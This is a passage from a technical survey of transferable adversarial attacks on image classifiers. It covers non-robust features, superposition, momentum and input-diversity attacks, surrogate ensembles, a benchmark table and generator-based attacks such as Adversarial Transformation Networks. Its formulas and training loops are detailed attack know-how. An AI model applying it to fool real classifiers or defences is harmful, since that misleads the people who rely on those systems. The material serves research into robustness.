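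so the surrogate should see the target class while the helpers go on seeing the true one. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary targeted attack produced the chosen label on 99.6% of images on the surrogate and 52.1% on a newly trained network. The modified attack achieved 98.6% on the surrogate but only 0.8% on a new network, even though that network wasn't one of the helpers.

Nakkiran then repeated the moved-label experiment. After training on the non-transferring examples, a network gave clean images their true label only 2.5% of the time and the moved label 75.9% of the time. It had learned from the visible content, as a person would. With examples from the ordinary attack, the network gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the moved label 40.4% of the time. This was a weaker result than Ilyas and colleagues', so the balance between visible content and perturbation depends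 on the details of the attack.

Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data with no fragile patterns. The images were black or white squares with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule classifies these squares robustly, but when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

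Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that a new network trained on the non-transferring examples learned almost nothing useful, as their account predicts, and that this result fell on the same trend line as the five architectures. I-FGSM and similar attacks find both kinds of weakness, but the helper networks filter out whatever other models would respond to, which removes the useful features too. This is better evidence than the original correlation, because Nakkiran changed transfer directly and learnability changed too.

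The share of adversarial examples that don't transfer depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each perturbation changed the average output of four other networks with the same design and training. They called a perturbation a "bug" if it changed this output by less than a tenth of the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes. The share of successful adversarial examples that were bugs fell from 64.3% at a budget of 1/255 to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that very small perturbations fool the surrogate but rarely fool other models.

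The measure is partly circular as evidence about transfer because it identifies useful features by their effect on other networks. But Crawford and colleagues also ran a check that involves only the surrogate. When they slightly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured ordinary adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the target label. After the same changes, 85.7% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to their original label, so those examples depend much more on the exact arrangement of pixels.

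### Alignment after one training step

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found signs of transfer before networks' accuracy had improved, though transfer should appear only after networks have learned something if it comes from learned features. Two fully connected networks, trained to tell cats from dogs, began with adversarial directions about 90 degrees apart, as expected of random vectors. After one training step, each on a different batch of 128 images, the average angle was below 40 degrees. Both networks were still at 50% accuracy; one began to improve at the third step and the other at the tenth. Convolutional networks showed the effect too.

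BenShmuel traces transfer between two networks to the first layer, where the initial changes to the weights point in similar directions in both. In a fully connected network, the change to each neuron's incoming weights is a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Natural images have a lot in common, such as large smooth areas, which is probably why two such sums are alike even when the batches don't overlap. The adversarial direction then follows the weights. BenShmuel expects this could happen even with random noise as training data, where there is nothing to learn.

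The angles are somewhat weaker evidence for transfer than they appear. BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90 degrees from 180, so two nearly opposite directions count as aligned, even though a perturbation along one would lower the other network's loss. The effect is also weaker with plain gradient descent than with Adam, a common training method whose first step changes almost every weight by the full learning rate.

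Still, early alignment means similar adversarial directions don't prove that two models share useful features. Some of the transfer between trained networks may be left over from the start of training. But this alignment can't easily explain the moved-label experiment, because perturbations that reflect only what all images have in common would not teach a network to distinguish ten classes.

### Universal perturbations

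A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it can't depend on the shape of the decision boundary around any one of them. Jetley and colleagues found patterns that change the predicted class, such as the diamond stripes, and Ilyas and colleagues regard these patterns as non-robust features.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested what a network responds to in a photograph with such a perturbation added. They fed the image $a$, the perturbation $b$ and their sum $a+b$ separately to the ImageNet network VGG-19, which gives each input 1,000 scores, one per label. They then calculated how strongly the scores for the sum correlate with those for each part. To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. When the network gave the sum the same label as one of the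 two photographs, the sum's scores correlated more strongly with that photograph's scores 96% of the time.

When Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to an image, the model's scores for the sum followed its scores for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with its scores for the image alone. They concluded that the perturbation carries the dominant features and the image acts as noise, whereas to a person the perturbation looks like the noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, but less strongly.

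Perturbations from a per-image attack, by contrast, acted like noise when given to the network alone. When they were added to the image, the network's scores stayed closer to those for the original image, although the label changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these perturbations form features only in combination with their image. That would explain why per-image perturbations could still teach a network useful features in the moved-label experiment, where the network always saw the two together.

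If images act only as noise relative to the perturbation, an attacker shouldn't need the victim's training images. Zhang and colleagues made targeted universal perturbations using unrelated photographs as background, and these worked about as well as perturbations made with the original training data. This is a reason to try attacks that learn class patterns from many images. However, the correlations only show how one network responds, so other networks may not respond to the same patterns.

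### Different labels and different training tasks

If transfer depends on patterns in the data, attacks should transfer better from a surrogate whose gradient follows those patterns. In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned surrogates so that their gradients pointed towards images typical of a class. This improved the success of targeted attacks by up to 40%, and when large perturbations were allowed, the attack added visible corn texture to an image of a tree frog. But fine-tuning may also change the surrogate in other ways that help transfer.

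In a harder test, the surrogate and victim share no labels, so the surrogate has no decision boundary around the attacker's target class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, divided 30 groups of ImageNet classes into two halves and trained surrogates on one half and victims on the other. They first ran clean images from the surrogate's classes through the victim and recorded its predictions. If the victim tended to classify lizards as "snake", they used "lizard" as a stand-in for "snake" and used the surrogate to perturb images towards "lizard".

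With a budget of 16/255, an attack using a feature-level loss, defined on the surrogate's internal activations, pushed images towards "lizard", and the six victims classified them as "snake" 56.5% of the time on average. When the attack pushed images towards "small vehicle", the victims classified them as "large vehicle" 65.3% of the time. An attack on the surrogate's output labels achieved only 12.3% and 6.2%. Inkawhich and colleagues had expected this gap because an output-level attack is designed to cross boundaries between the surrogate's own labels, which are irrelevant to the victim.

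The method also worked from ImageNet surrogates to victims that classify scenes. Pushing images towards "mountain tent", as a stand-in for "campsite", produced the "campsite" label 59.5% of the time. But although boats resembled large vehicles to the victims, pushing images towards "boat" produced that label only 2.1% of the time. The comparison supports the idea that different tasks can share features, but those features needn't be fragile or invisible, since lizards and snakes, for example, both have scales.

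However, models trained on the same images don't always learn the same features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from an ordinary classifier and trained other networks on them without labels. One method, contrastive learning, teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image. On CIFAR-10, a contrastive network trained on non-robust features reached only 43% of the accuracy it reached with the original images, compared with 79% for robust features. Adversarial examples also rarely transferred between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This limits the shared-feature explanation of transfer but doesn't refute it for ordinary classifiers, which share both the images and the training method.

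According to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), networks with the same architecture learn significantly different internal representations when their training sets share only some classes.

### How networks store shared features

Two models can share a feature without storing it in the same activations. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that give identical outputs, where the second stores a rotated copy of the first's internal representation. Any change to the image affects both networks' outputs equally. But the best perturbation for the first network's activations has an expected effect of zero when added directly to the second's. With 512 dimensions, the effect is typically about 3.5% as large as on the first network, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

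Among ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random initialization, perturbations of the image transferred, but perturbations of the activations almost never did, except occasionally in the first layer. Attacks with feature-level losses use activations to choose a perturbation but still apply it to the image, so this result doesn't count against them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a mechanism by which shared data could lead to shared weaknesses. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions $v_i$ that stand for different features have to overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$, the network reads feature $j$ as

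$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

When a network's feature directions overlap, each feature receives interference from the others. An attacker can change many inputs slightly so that their interference adds up in favour of the wrong class. The best perturbation depends on the overlaps, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together. Two networks with the same overlaps therefore have the same best perturbation, even if their directions differ.

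In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues controlled which features tended to occur together. When the features were independent, each random starting point led the network to arrange them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred, and when correlations linked all the features, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Vision transformers trained from different starting points also had similar overlaps between classes in their representations, but these transfer rates come from the artificial networks.

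This explanation of the fragility differs from Ilyas and colleagues'. A pattern in the data may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. When the artificial networks had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in ordinary models as in robust ones.

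Adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples as a defence, also show that models can share robust features. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made using these models as surrogates transfer better, and attributes this to the surrogates' reliance on meaningful parts of the image that other models use too. If non-robust features were the only cause of transfer, adversarial training should reduce it, because it discourages reliance on those features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the image regions that different classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures, and transfer followed the same pattern. Among the adversarially trained models, a plain iterative gradient attack transferred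 about as well as OPS, an attack designed for transfer.

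## Overfitting to the surrogate and how per-image attacks reduce it

I-FGSM fools its surrogate almost every time, but taking more steps can make its adversarial examples worse at fooling other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked the convolutional network Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Single-step FGSM fooled this surrogate on 72.3% of images, and ten-step I-FGSM fooled it on all of them. Against the related network Inception-v4, FGSM's examples succeeded 28.2% of the time and I-FGSM's 22.8%.

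Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training data and then does badly on new data. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, spelled out the analogy. The adversarial example corresponds to the model's parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the victims to the test data. The attacker would like to raise the average loss over all the models that the victim might be, but can only compute the average over $N$ surrogates:

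$$L_P(x') = \mathbb{E}_f\big[L(f(x'), y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_S(x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_i(x'), y)$$

I-FGSM usually has $N=1$. It adjusts 150,528 colour values to fit a single item of training data, so it is very likely to overfit.

The overfitting analogy also helps explain why extra attack steps sometimes improve transfer and sometimes reduce it. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found that a five-step attack usually transferred better than FGSM. The extra steps raised the success rate from 38.5% to 73.6% when transferring from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161, a larger network of the same design, but lowered it from 14.8% to 10.8% when transferring from VGG-13 to ResNet-101. An attack overfitted to the surrogate can still work on a victim with the same architecture, just as an overfitted model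 still does well on test data that closely resemble its training data.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues blame I-FGSM's poor transfer on local maxima of the surrogate's loss, such as the small hole that Liu and colleagues found in VGG-16's correct region. I-FGSM follows the latest gradient wherever it points, so it easily gets stuck in one. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

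$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t^{adv}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t^{adv}), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The division puts all the gradients on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how quickly the weight of older gradients in the total shrinks. Transfer was best at about $\mu = 1$, where all gradients keep their full weight.

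Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is 3, −1, 2 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, which returns it to where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals of the gradient are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves the value up four times.

MI-FGSM still fooled Inception-v3 on every image, and its success against Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%. Its steps pointed in more consistent directions than I-FGSM's, which fits the explanation that it escapes poor maxima. But Dong and colleagues mention that some of the gain may come from using more of the perturbation budget. Steadier steps cancel out less, so the final perturbation is larger in Euclidean length even though the maximum-norm budget is the same.

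### Averaging over altered inputs

Wu and colleagues proposed that the surrogate's loss is rough at small scales, so its gradient at any one point contains noise specific to that network. They smoothed out the noise by averaging the gradient over $m$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $\xi_i$ added:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f_s(x+\xi_i), y), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

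The cosine between this average and the victim's gradient rose steadily with $m$, so smoothing improves gradient alignment. Wu and colleagues then split ResNet-34's gradient at one image into the smoothed direction and the perpendicular remainder. A small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's prediction. A small step in the smoothed direction also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not.

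Averaging over 20 copies takes 20 gradient computations per step, so Wu and colleagues gave both attacks 100 computations per image, enough for 100 steps of I-FGSM or five of the smoothed attack. Smoothing raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% for transfer from VGG-13 to ResNet-152. This is good evidence that smoothing itself helps. Their comparison with momentum is less fair because both attacks took five steps, so the smoothed one used 20 times as many gradients.

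The noise must be large enough to smooth the loss but small enough that the average still describes the area around the image. The best standard deviation was about 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. Smoothing also can't make up for a poor surrogate. When the surrogate was LeNet, an old network with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the transfer rate to a ResNet only from 30.8% to 31.7%.

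Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) also samples points around the current image. As Gu and colleagues describe, it weights their gradients by how relevant they are to the gradient at the image itself. It takes smaller steps where the sign of the perturbation keeps flipping.

Other attacks alter the image in ways that a classifier should tolerate. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the attack randomly resizes and pads the image before half of its gradient computations. Each step uses only one version of the image, so the averaging happens over the course of the attack and adds almost no computation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 15/255, this raised success against Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Momentum alone achieved 36.6%, and the two methods together achieved 63.9%, so they seem to fix partly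 different problems. Altering the image at every step improved transfer further but reduced white-box success, which is expected if the attack fits the surrogate less closely.

Lin and colleagues explain why this resembles attacking several models. If an alteration $T$ barely changes the loss on clean images, then $f_s(T(x))$ is itself a working classifier, with different gradients from $f_s(x)$. They found that the loss hardly changed when they multiplied all the colour values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3. Their attack therefore maximises the average loss over progressively darker copies:

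$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} L\big(f_s(x'/2^i), y\big)$$

These extra classifiers all share the surrogate's parameters, so they vary much less than separately trained models. According to *The Scissors Effect* (2026), random resizing makes transfer worse when the surrogate is robust to adversarial examples.

### Choosing and retraining the surrogate

An attacker can also keep the same attack but use a better surrogate. Wu and colleagues found that the best surrogates on ImageNet combined high accuracy with relatively few parameters. On MNIST, adversarial examples made on a linear classifier fooled the other networks 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 29% to 31% for those made on a network with eight hidden layers. Transfer was also asymmetric. The five-step attack succeeded 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 but only 15.9% of the time in the other direction. Wu and colleagues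 conclude that similar decision boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions. That is true, though VGG-13 may also be easier to fool.

Adversarially trained surrogates gave better transfer than ordinary ones in *Defense That Attacks*, but more robustness isn't always better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that slightly robust surrogates work best because of a trade-off. Adversarial training smooths the model, but it also shifts the training data away from natural images, which makes the model's gradients less like those of ordinary models.

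*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and tested one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The surrogate's robustness had no consistent relation to transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. All ten were defended, so the result doesn't contradict the advantage of defended surrogates over ordinary ones.

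The fine-tuning method of Zhu and colleagues is called the Distribution-Relevant Attack, or DRA. They reasoned that most models will misclassify an image that no longer looks typical of its class. The direction to follow is then the gradient of $\log p_D(x \mid y)$, where $p_D(x \mid y)$ is the density of real images with label $y$. An ordinary attack follows the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the surrogate's own log-probability for the label. Fine-tuning brings the two together while keeping the surrogate accurate. In outline, it minimises

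$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_x \log p_D(x \mid y)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Nobody knows $p_D$, but score matching, a technique from image generation, makes it possible to learn its gradient from example images. The attacker then runs an ordinary per-image attack on the fine-tuned surrogate.

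Qin, Xiong and colleagues, in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, trained for transfer directly. At each training step, they attack the surrogate $M_\theta$, test the resulting images on ordinary models $f_i$, and adjust $\theta$ to raise those models' losses:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_i(A(M_\theta, x, y)), y\big)\Big]$$

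Here $A$ is the attack. Its sign operation has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would block training. Qin and colleagues therefore add smooth terms during training and use the ordinary attack afterwards.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

The most direct cure for overfitting is more training data, which here means more surrogates. Dong and colleagues average the models' logits, the scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities:

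$$L\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x'),\, y\Big), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" attacks three networks together by averaging their logits, then tests the resulting images on a fourth. I-FGSM fooled the fourth network 43.5–72.1% of the time, depending on which network was held out, and adding momentum raised this range to 69.6–87.9%. Averaging probabilities or losses instead of logits gave worse transfer every time.

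Each additional surrogate requires more computation. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a momentum attack using four convolutional networks as surrogates fooled eight victim models 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 93.2% using 20 networks. Drawing a random four of the 20 at each step achieved 88.4%, with the same number of gradient computations as a fixed four. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the variety of models used over the whole attack.

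Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, a theory presented at the ICML conference in 2025, define the transferability error of $x'$ as the gap between its average loss over all possible models and the highest average loss available within the budget. For two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and a squared loss, this error splits into three parts:

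$$TE(x') = L_P(x^*) - \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x') - y\big)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\big(f(x')\big)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

where $x^*$ is the most transferable example within the budget and $\bar f$ is the models' average output. $L_P(x^*)$ is a constant, so the error falls when the models are more wrong on average or when they disagree more.

A larger diversity term raises the average loss but doesn't always mean that more models are fooled. Suppose the true label is +1. If two models both output −1, both are wrong and the average loss is 4. If one outputs −3 and the other +1, the average output is the same and the average loss is 8, but only one model is wrong. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, which used 54 small networks to attack a ResNet-18, the diversity term was about a tenth of the loss as the attack progressed. When they added more surrogates on CIFAR-10,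 the diversity term was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term, and nearly all the improvement came from vulnerability.

They also prove an upper bound on the error, which tightens with more surrogates, simpler surrogates, and surrogates whose parameters depend less on one another. The main version of the bound assumes the victim comes from the same model family as the surrogates, so it doesn't directly cover transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers.

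### How much the remedies gain

Papers on these attacks use different surrogates, victims and budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran them all in one setting:

- **Images:** 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels.
- **Surrogate:** ResNet-50, unless the method requires another.
- **Ordinary victims:** three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformer-based models (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).
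- **Defences:** an adversarially trained model, a classifier that averages its predictions over random noise, and three methods that try to remove the perturbation first.
- **Attack:** the usual budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Methods that alter the input, the loss or the surrogate use momentum by default.

ViT, the original vision transformer, was usually the hardest of the ordinary victims:

| Attack | Main change to I-FGSM | ResNet-50 | Swin | ViT |
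|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 99.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| Input diversity | Random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Ensemble | Four convolutional surrogates | 99.4% | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| GRA | Weighted average of nearby gradients | 97.5% | 70.9% | 46.3% |
| MEF | Search for regions where the loss stays high | 99.3% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
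| DRA | Surrogate fine-tuned to follow the data distribution | 94.3% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| OPS | Many input alterations with random perturbations | 99.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Momentum and OPS are almost equally successful against the surrogate, ResNet-50, but OPS fools ViT about six times as often. White-box success is therefore almost useless for predicting how well these attacks transfer. Retraining the surrogate doesn't guarantee a large gain in transferability, since Qin and colleagues' retraining method had a success rate of only 20.4% on ViT.

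The ranking doesn't account for how much computation each attack uses. Every attack takes ten steps, but some compute many gradients at each step, and Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between different categories of attack can mislead. Wu and colleagues' test with equal numbers of gradients suggests that extra computation doesn't explain all of the gain from averaging. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that changing the surrogate can by itself produce high success rates in this kind of test, which can make an attack seem more transferable than it is.

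Results on the adversarially trained model are harder to interpret. I-FGSM scores 39.7% and momentum 40.6%, probably because the model misclassifies many of these photographs even when clean. DRA scores 70.8%, a clear improvement.

Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones that the papers introducing them did not compare against. For example, AI-FGTM, a later momentum-based attack, reaches 13.2% on ViT, less than MI-FGSM.

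Any direct mapping has to beat these stronger baselines to show that it transfers better. A generator that fooled ViT on 40% of images would do much better than I-FGSM but worse than GRA, which uses the same surrogate and needs no training. DRA is a particularly useful comparison because it also learns from a large set of images beforehand but optimises each adversarial example separately.

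## How an attack that maps images directly is built and trained

While the attacker trains a direct-mapping attack, only the parameters of the generator $G_\theta$ change, and those of the surrogate stay fixed.

### The training loop

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the loop as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of images from the training set.
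2. Pass each image $x$ through the generator, which outputs an image of the same size, with no limit on how far it may differ from $x$.
3. Clip the output so that no colour value lies more than $\epsilon$ from its original. This gives $x'$.
4. Pass $x'$ through the surrogate and compute the loss.
5. Work backwards through the surrogate, the clipping and the generator to find how the loss depends on each of the generator's parameters.
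6. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and return to step 1.

To attack a new image, the attacker runs only steps 2 and 3. Six years later, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025) built on essentially the same loop in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*.

Steps 5 and 6 amount to the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} J_\theta(x_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{x'} L(f_s(x_i'), y_i)$$

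where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $J_\theta(x_i)$ describes how the clipped output for image $x_i$ changes with the parameters. The last factor is the same gradient that I-FGSM would follow at $x_i'$. I-FGSM uses it to change that one image and then throws it away. Generator training uses it to change parameters that all images share, so an adjustment that helps on one image but hurts on most of the others tends to cancel out.

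However, this objective averages over images and uses the same surrogate in every term, so it does not reward the generator for fooling any other model. In the overfitting analogy of Lin and colleagues, the surrogates are the training data, so a generator trained on one surrogate has only one training example.

Jeong and colleagues use a feature-level loss instead of cross-entropy. It trains the attack to make the surrogate's internal activations for the altered image differ as much as possible from those for the clean image.

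Generators for ImageNet often use the same design as networks that repaint photographs in an artist's style. The first layers shrink the image, a series of blocks processes the small version, and the last layers enlarge it again. Jeong and colleagues split the activations of each block in six such generators into two clusters and compared the result with the true outline of the object in the photograph. In all six, the overlap was smaller in the late blocks than in the early ones, so the generators gradually lose information about where the object is.

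### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, introduced the approach. Their attacks were targeted, with a separate generator for each target class $y^t$, and each generator minimised

$$\sum_i \beta\, L_2\big(G_\theta(x_i),\, x_i\big) + L_2\big(f_s(G_\theta(x_i)),\, r(f_s(x_i), y^t)\big)$$

where $L_2$ measures Euclidean distance. The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second pulls the surrogate's output towards $r$, a list of probabilities with the target class on top.

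To compute $r$, they took the surrogate's probabilities for the clean image, replaced the target class's probability with $\alpha$ times the highest one, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose the surrogate gives a photograph 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "frog", the target is "frog", and $\alpha = 1.5$. The value for "frog" becomes 1.05, and rescaling gives 0.36 for "cat", 0.10 for "dog" and 0.54 for "frog". "Cat" still ranks above "dog", so the image has to change less than it would if the surrogate had to give "frog" a probability of 1. The method needs no true labels, because everything in the objective comes from the images and the surrogate.

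The weight $\beta$ controls the balance between attack success and visible damage to the image. On MNIST, the surrogate assigned the target label to 61.8% of one convolutional generator's images at $\beta = 0.010$ and 89.2% at $\beta = 0.001$, but the digits looked less like the originals at the lower value.

Baluja and Fischer tried two forms of generator. In the perturbation form, a network $P_\theta$ outputs a change, which the generator adds to the image:

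$$G_\theta(x) = \tanh\big(x + P_\theta(x)\big)$$

The tanh function maps every value into the valid range. In the redrawing form, the network outputs an entire new image, so it has to learn both to copy the original and to fool the surrogate.

They compared the two on ImageNet, with a large convolutional network, Inception-ResNet-v2, as the surrogate. One generator architecture appeared in both forms, and these are its white-box success rates:

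| Target class | Perturbation form | Redrawing form |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 66.0% | 83.0% |
| Soccer ball | 56.5% | 92.1% |
| Volcano | 0.2% | 88.1% |
| Zebra | 43.2% | 88.2% |

The perturbation generators added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, and another generator of this form left a faint soccer ball in one corner. Such a generator has learned little more than a universal perturbation. The redrawing generators altered each image differently, though they also blurred edges and fine detail. Baluja and Fischer trained all the generators with the same settings, so the perturbation generators may have needed different ones.

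### Poor transfer from a single surrogate

A generator that has learned from a whole training set might be expected to pick up weaknesses that many models share. Baluja and Fischer tested this on MNIST with five small convolutional networks, all between 98.5% and 99.1% accurate. They trained one set of generators on a single surrogate and another set on three surrogates at once, both with $\beta = 0.005$. The figures show how often each network gave the target label:

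| Network | Trained on one surrogate | Trained on three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Primary network | 82.5% (surrogate) | 93.6% (surrogate) |
| Same design, different starting weights | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Three layers of 4×4 filters | 16.1% | 88.1% (surrogate) |
| Three layers of 3×3 filters | 7.7% | 82.7% (surrogate) |
| One layer of 3×3 filters | 28.9% | 64.1% |

Training the generators on many images did not make up for training them against only one network. Although they were trained on the entire training set, they usually failed to fool other networks, even one of the same design. Adding two surrogate networks more than doubled the success rate on both networks still excluded from training.

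A heavier distance penalty gave a further sign of overfitting. When Baluja and Fischer raised $\beta$ to 0.010 for the generators with three surrogates, success fell by about four percentage points on each surrogate but rose to 37.9% and 70.2% on the two unseen networks. The gains are small and could be due to chance, since there was only one training run for each target.

This result shows that a direct mapping doesn't guarantee transfer. Baluja and Fischer ran no per-image attack on the same networks, so we can't conclude that a direct mapping transfers worse than a per-image attack. Their attacks were also targeted, which makes transfer harder, and the objective trained the generator to preserve the surrogate's ranking of the other classes, which may have tied the generator more closely to that surrogate.

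### Generative Adversarial Perturbations

Baluja and Fischer's distance penalty discourages large changes but sets no budget. A generator that stays close to its training images can still make a large change to a new one, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *GAP++*. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, had already replaced the penalty with a hard limit. Their generator outputs a perturbation $p$, which they scale down if it is too large:

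$$\delta = p \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|p\|_\infty}\right)$$

They then add $\delta$ to the image and clip the sum to the valid range of colours.

Scaling and clipping can turn the same output into different perturbations. With a budget of 16, for example, clipping turns raw values of 160, 8 and −4 into 16, 8 and −4, while scaling turns them into 16, 0.8 and −0.4. Under scaling, one extreme value shrinks all the others, so the generator has to learn to spread its changes evenly. Under clipping, a slight change to a raw value beyond the limit doesn't affect the image, so the colour value contributes nothing to the parameter update.

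For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues minimised $-\log L(f_s(x'), y)$, where $L$ is the cross-entropy. The gradient of $\log L$ is the gradient of $L$ divided by $L$, so an image on which the surrogate's loss is 10 contributes a tenth of the gradient it would under plain cross-entropy, and an image with a loss of 0.1 contributes ten times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the images for which the generator doesn't yet fool the surrogate. An alternative loss, which worked about as well, pushed each image towards the surrogate's least likely class.

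The same kind of generator can also produce a universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, if its input is a fixed random pattern. Comparing the two kinds of perturbation shows how much it helps to use the image as input. With a budget of 10/255, image-dependent perturbations changed Inception-v3's prediction on 98.3% of images, compared with 82.7% for a universal perturbation. For targeted attacks on the same network, the average success rates over ten target classes were 89.1% for image-dependent perturbations and 52.0% for universal ones.

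On VGG-16, though, the image-dependent generator did slightly worse than the universal perturbation, at 80.8% against 83.7%. A flexible enough generator could have ignored the image and output the universal perturbation for every image, so training evidently didn't produce the best mapping available.

Poursaeed and colleagues reported transfer only for universal perturbations, so their figures are indirect evidence about mappings that depend on the image. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 2,000, which changes a typical colour value by about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation trained on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 89.6% of images and ResNet-152 on 52.2%. One trained on ResNet-152 fooled the two VGG networks on only 31% to 32% of images.

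Training on VGG-16 and VGG-19 together raised success on ResNet-152 to 54.1%, a much smaller gain than Baluja and Fischer's. This is probably because the two networks have nearly the same design, so the second adds little variety.

### One generator for many target classes

A separate generator for each target class is impractical on ImageNet, where there are 1,000 of them. Mao and colleagues gave a single generator the target label as a second input, which joins the image's activations just before the enlarging layers. They trained it on every combination of image and target:

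$$\min_\theta \sum_{x} \sum_{y^t \neq f_s(x)} L\big(f_s(G_\theta(x, y^t)),\, y^t\big)$$

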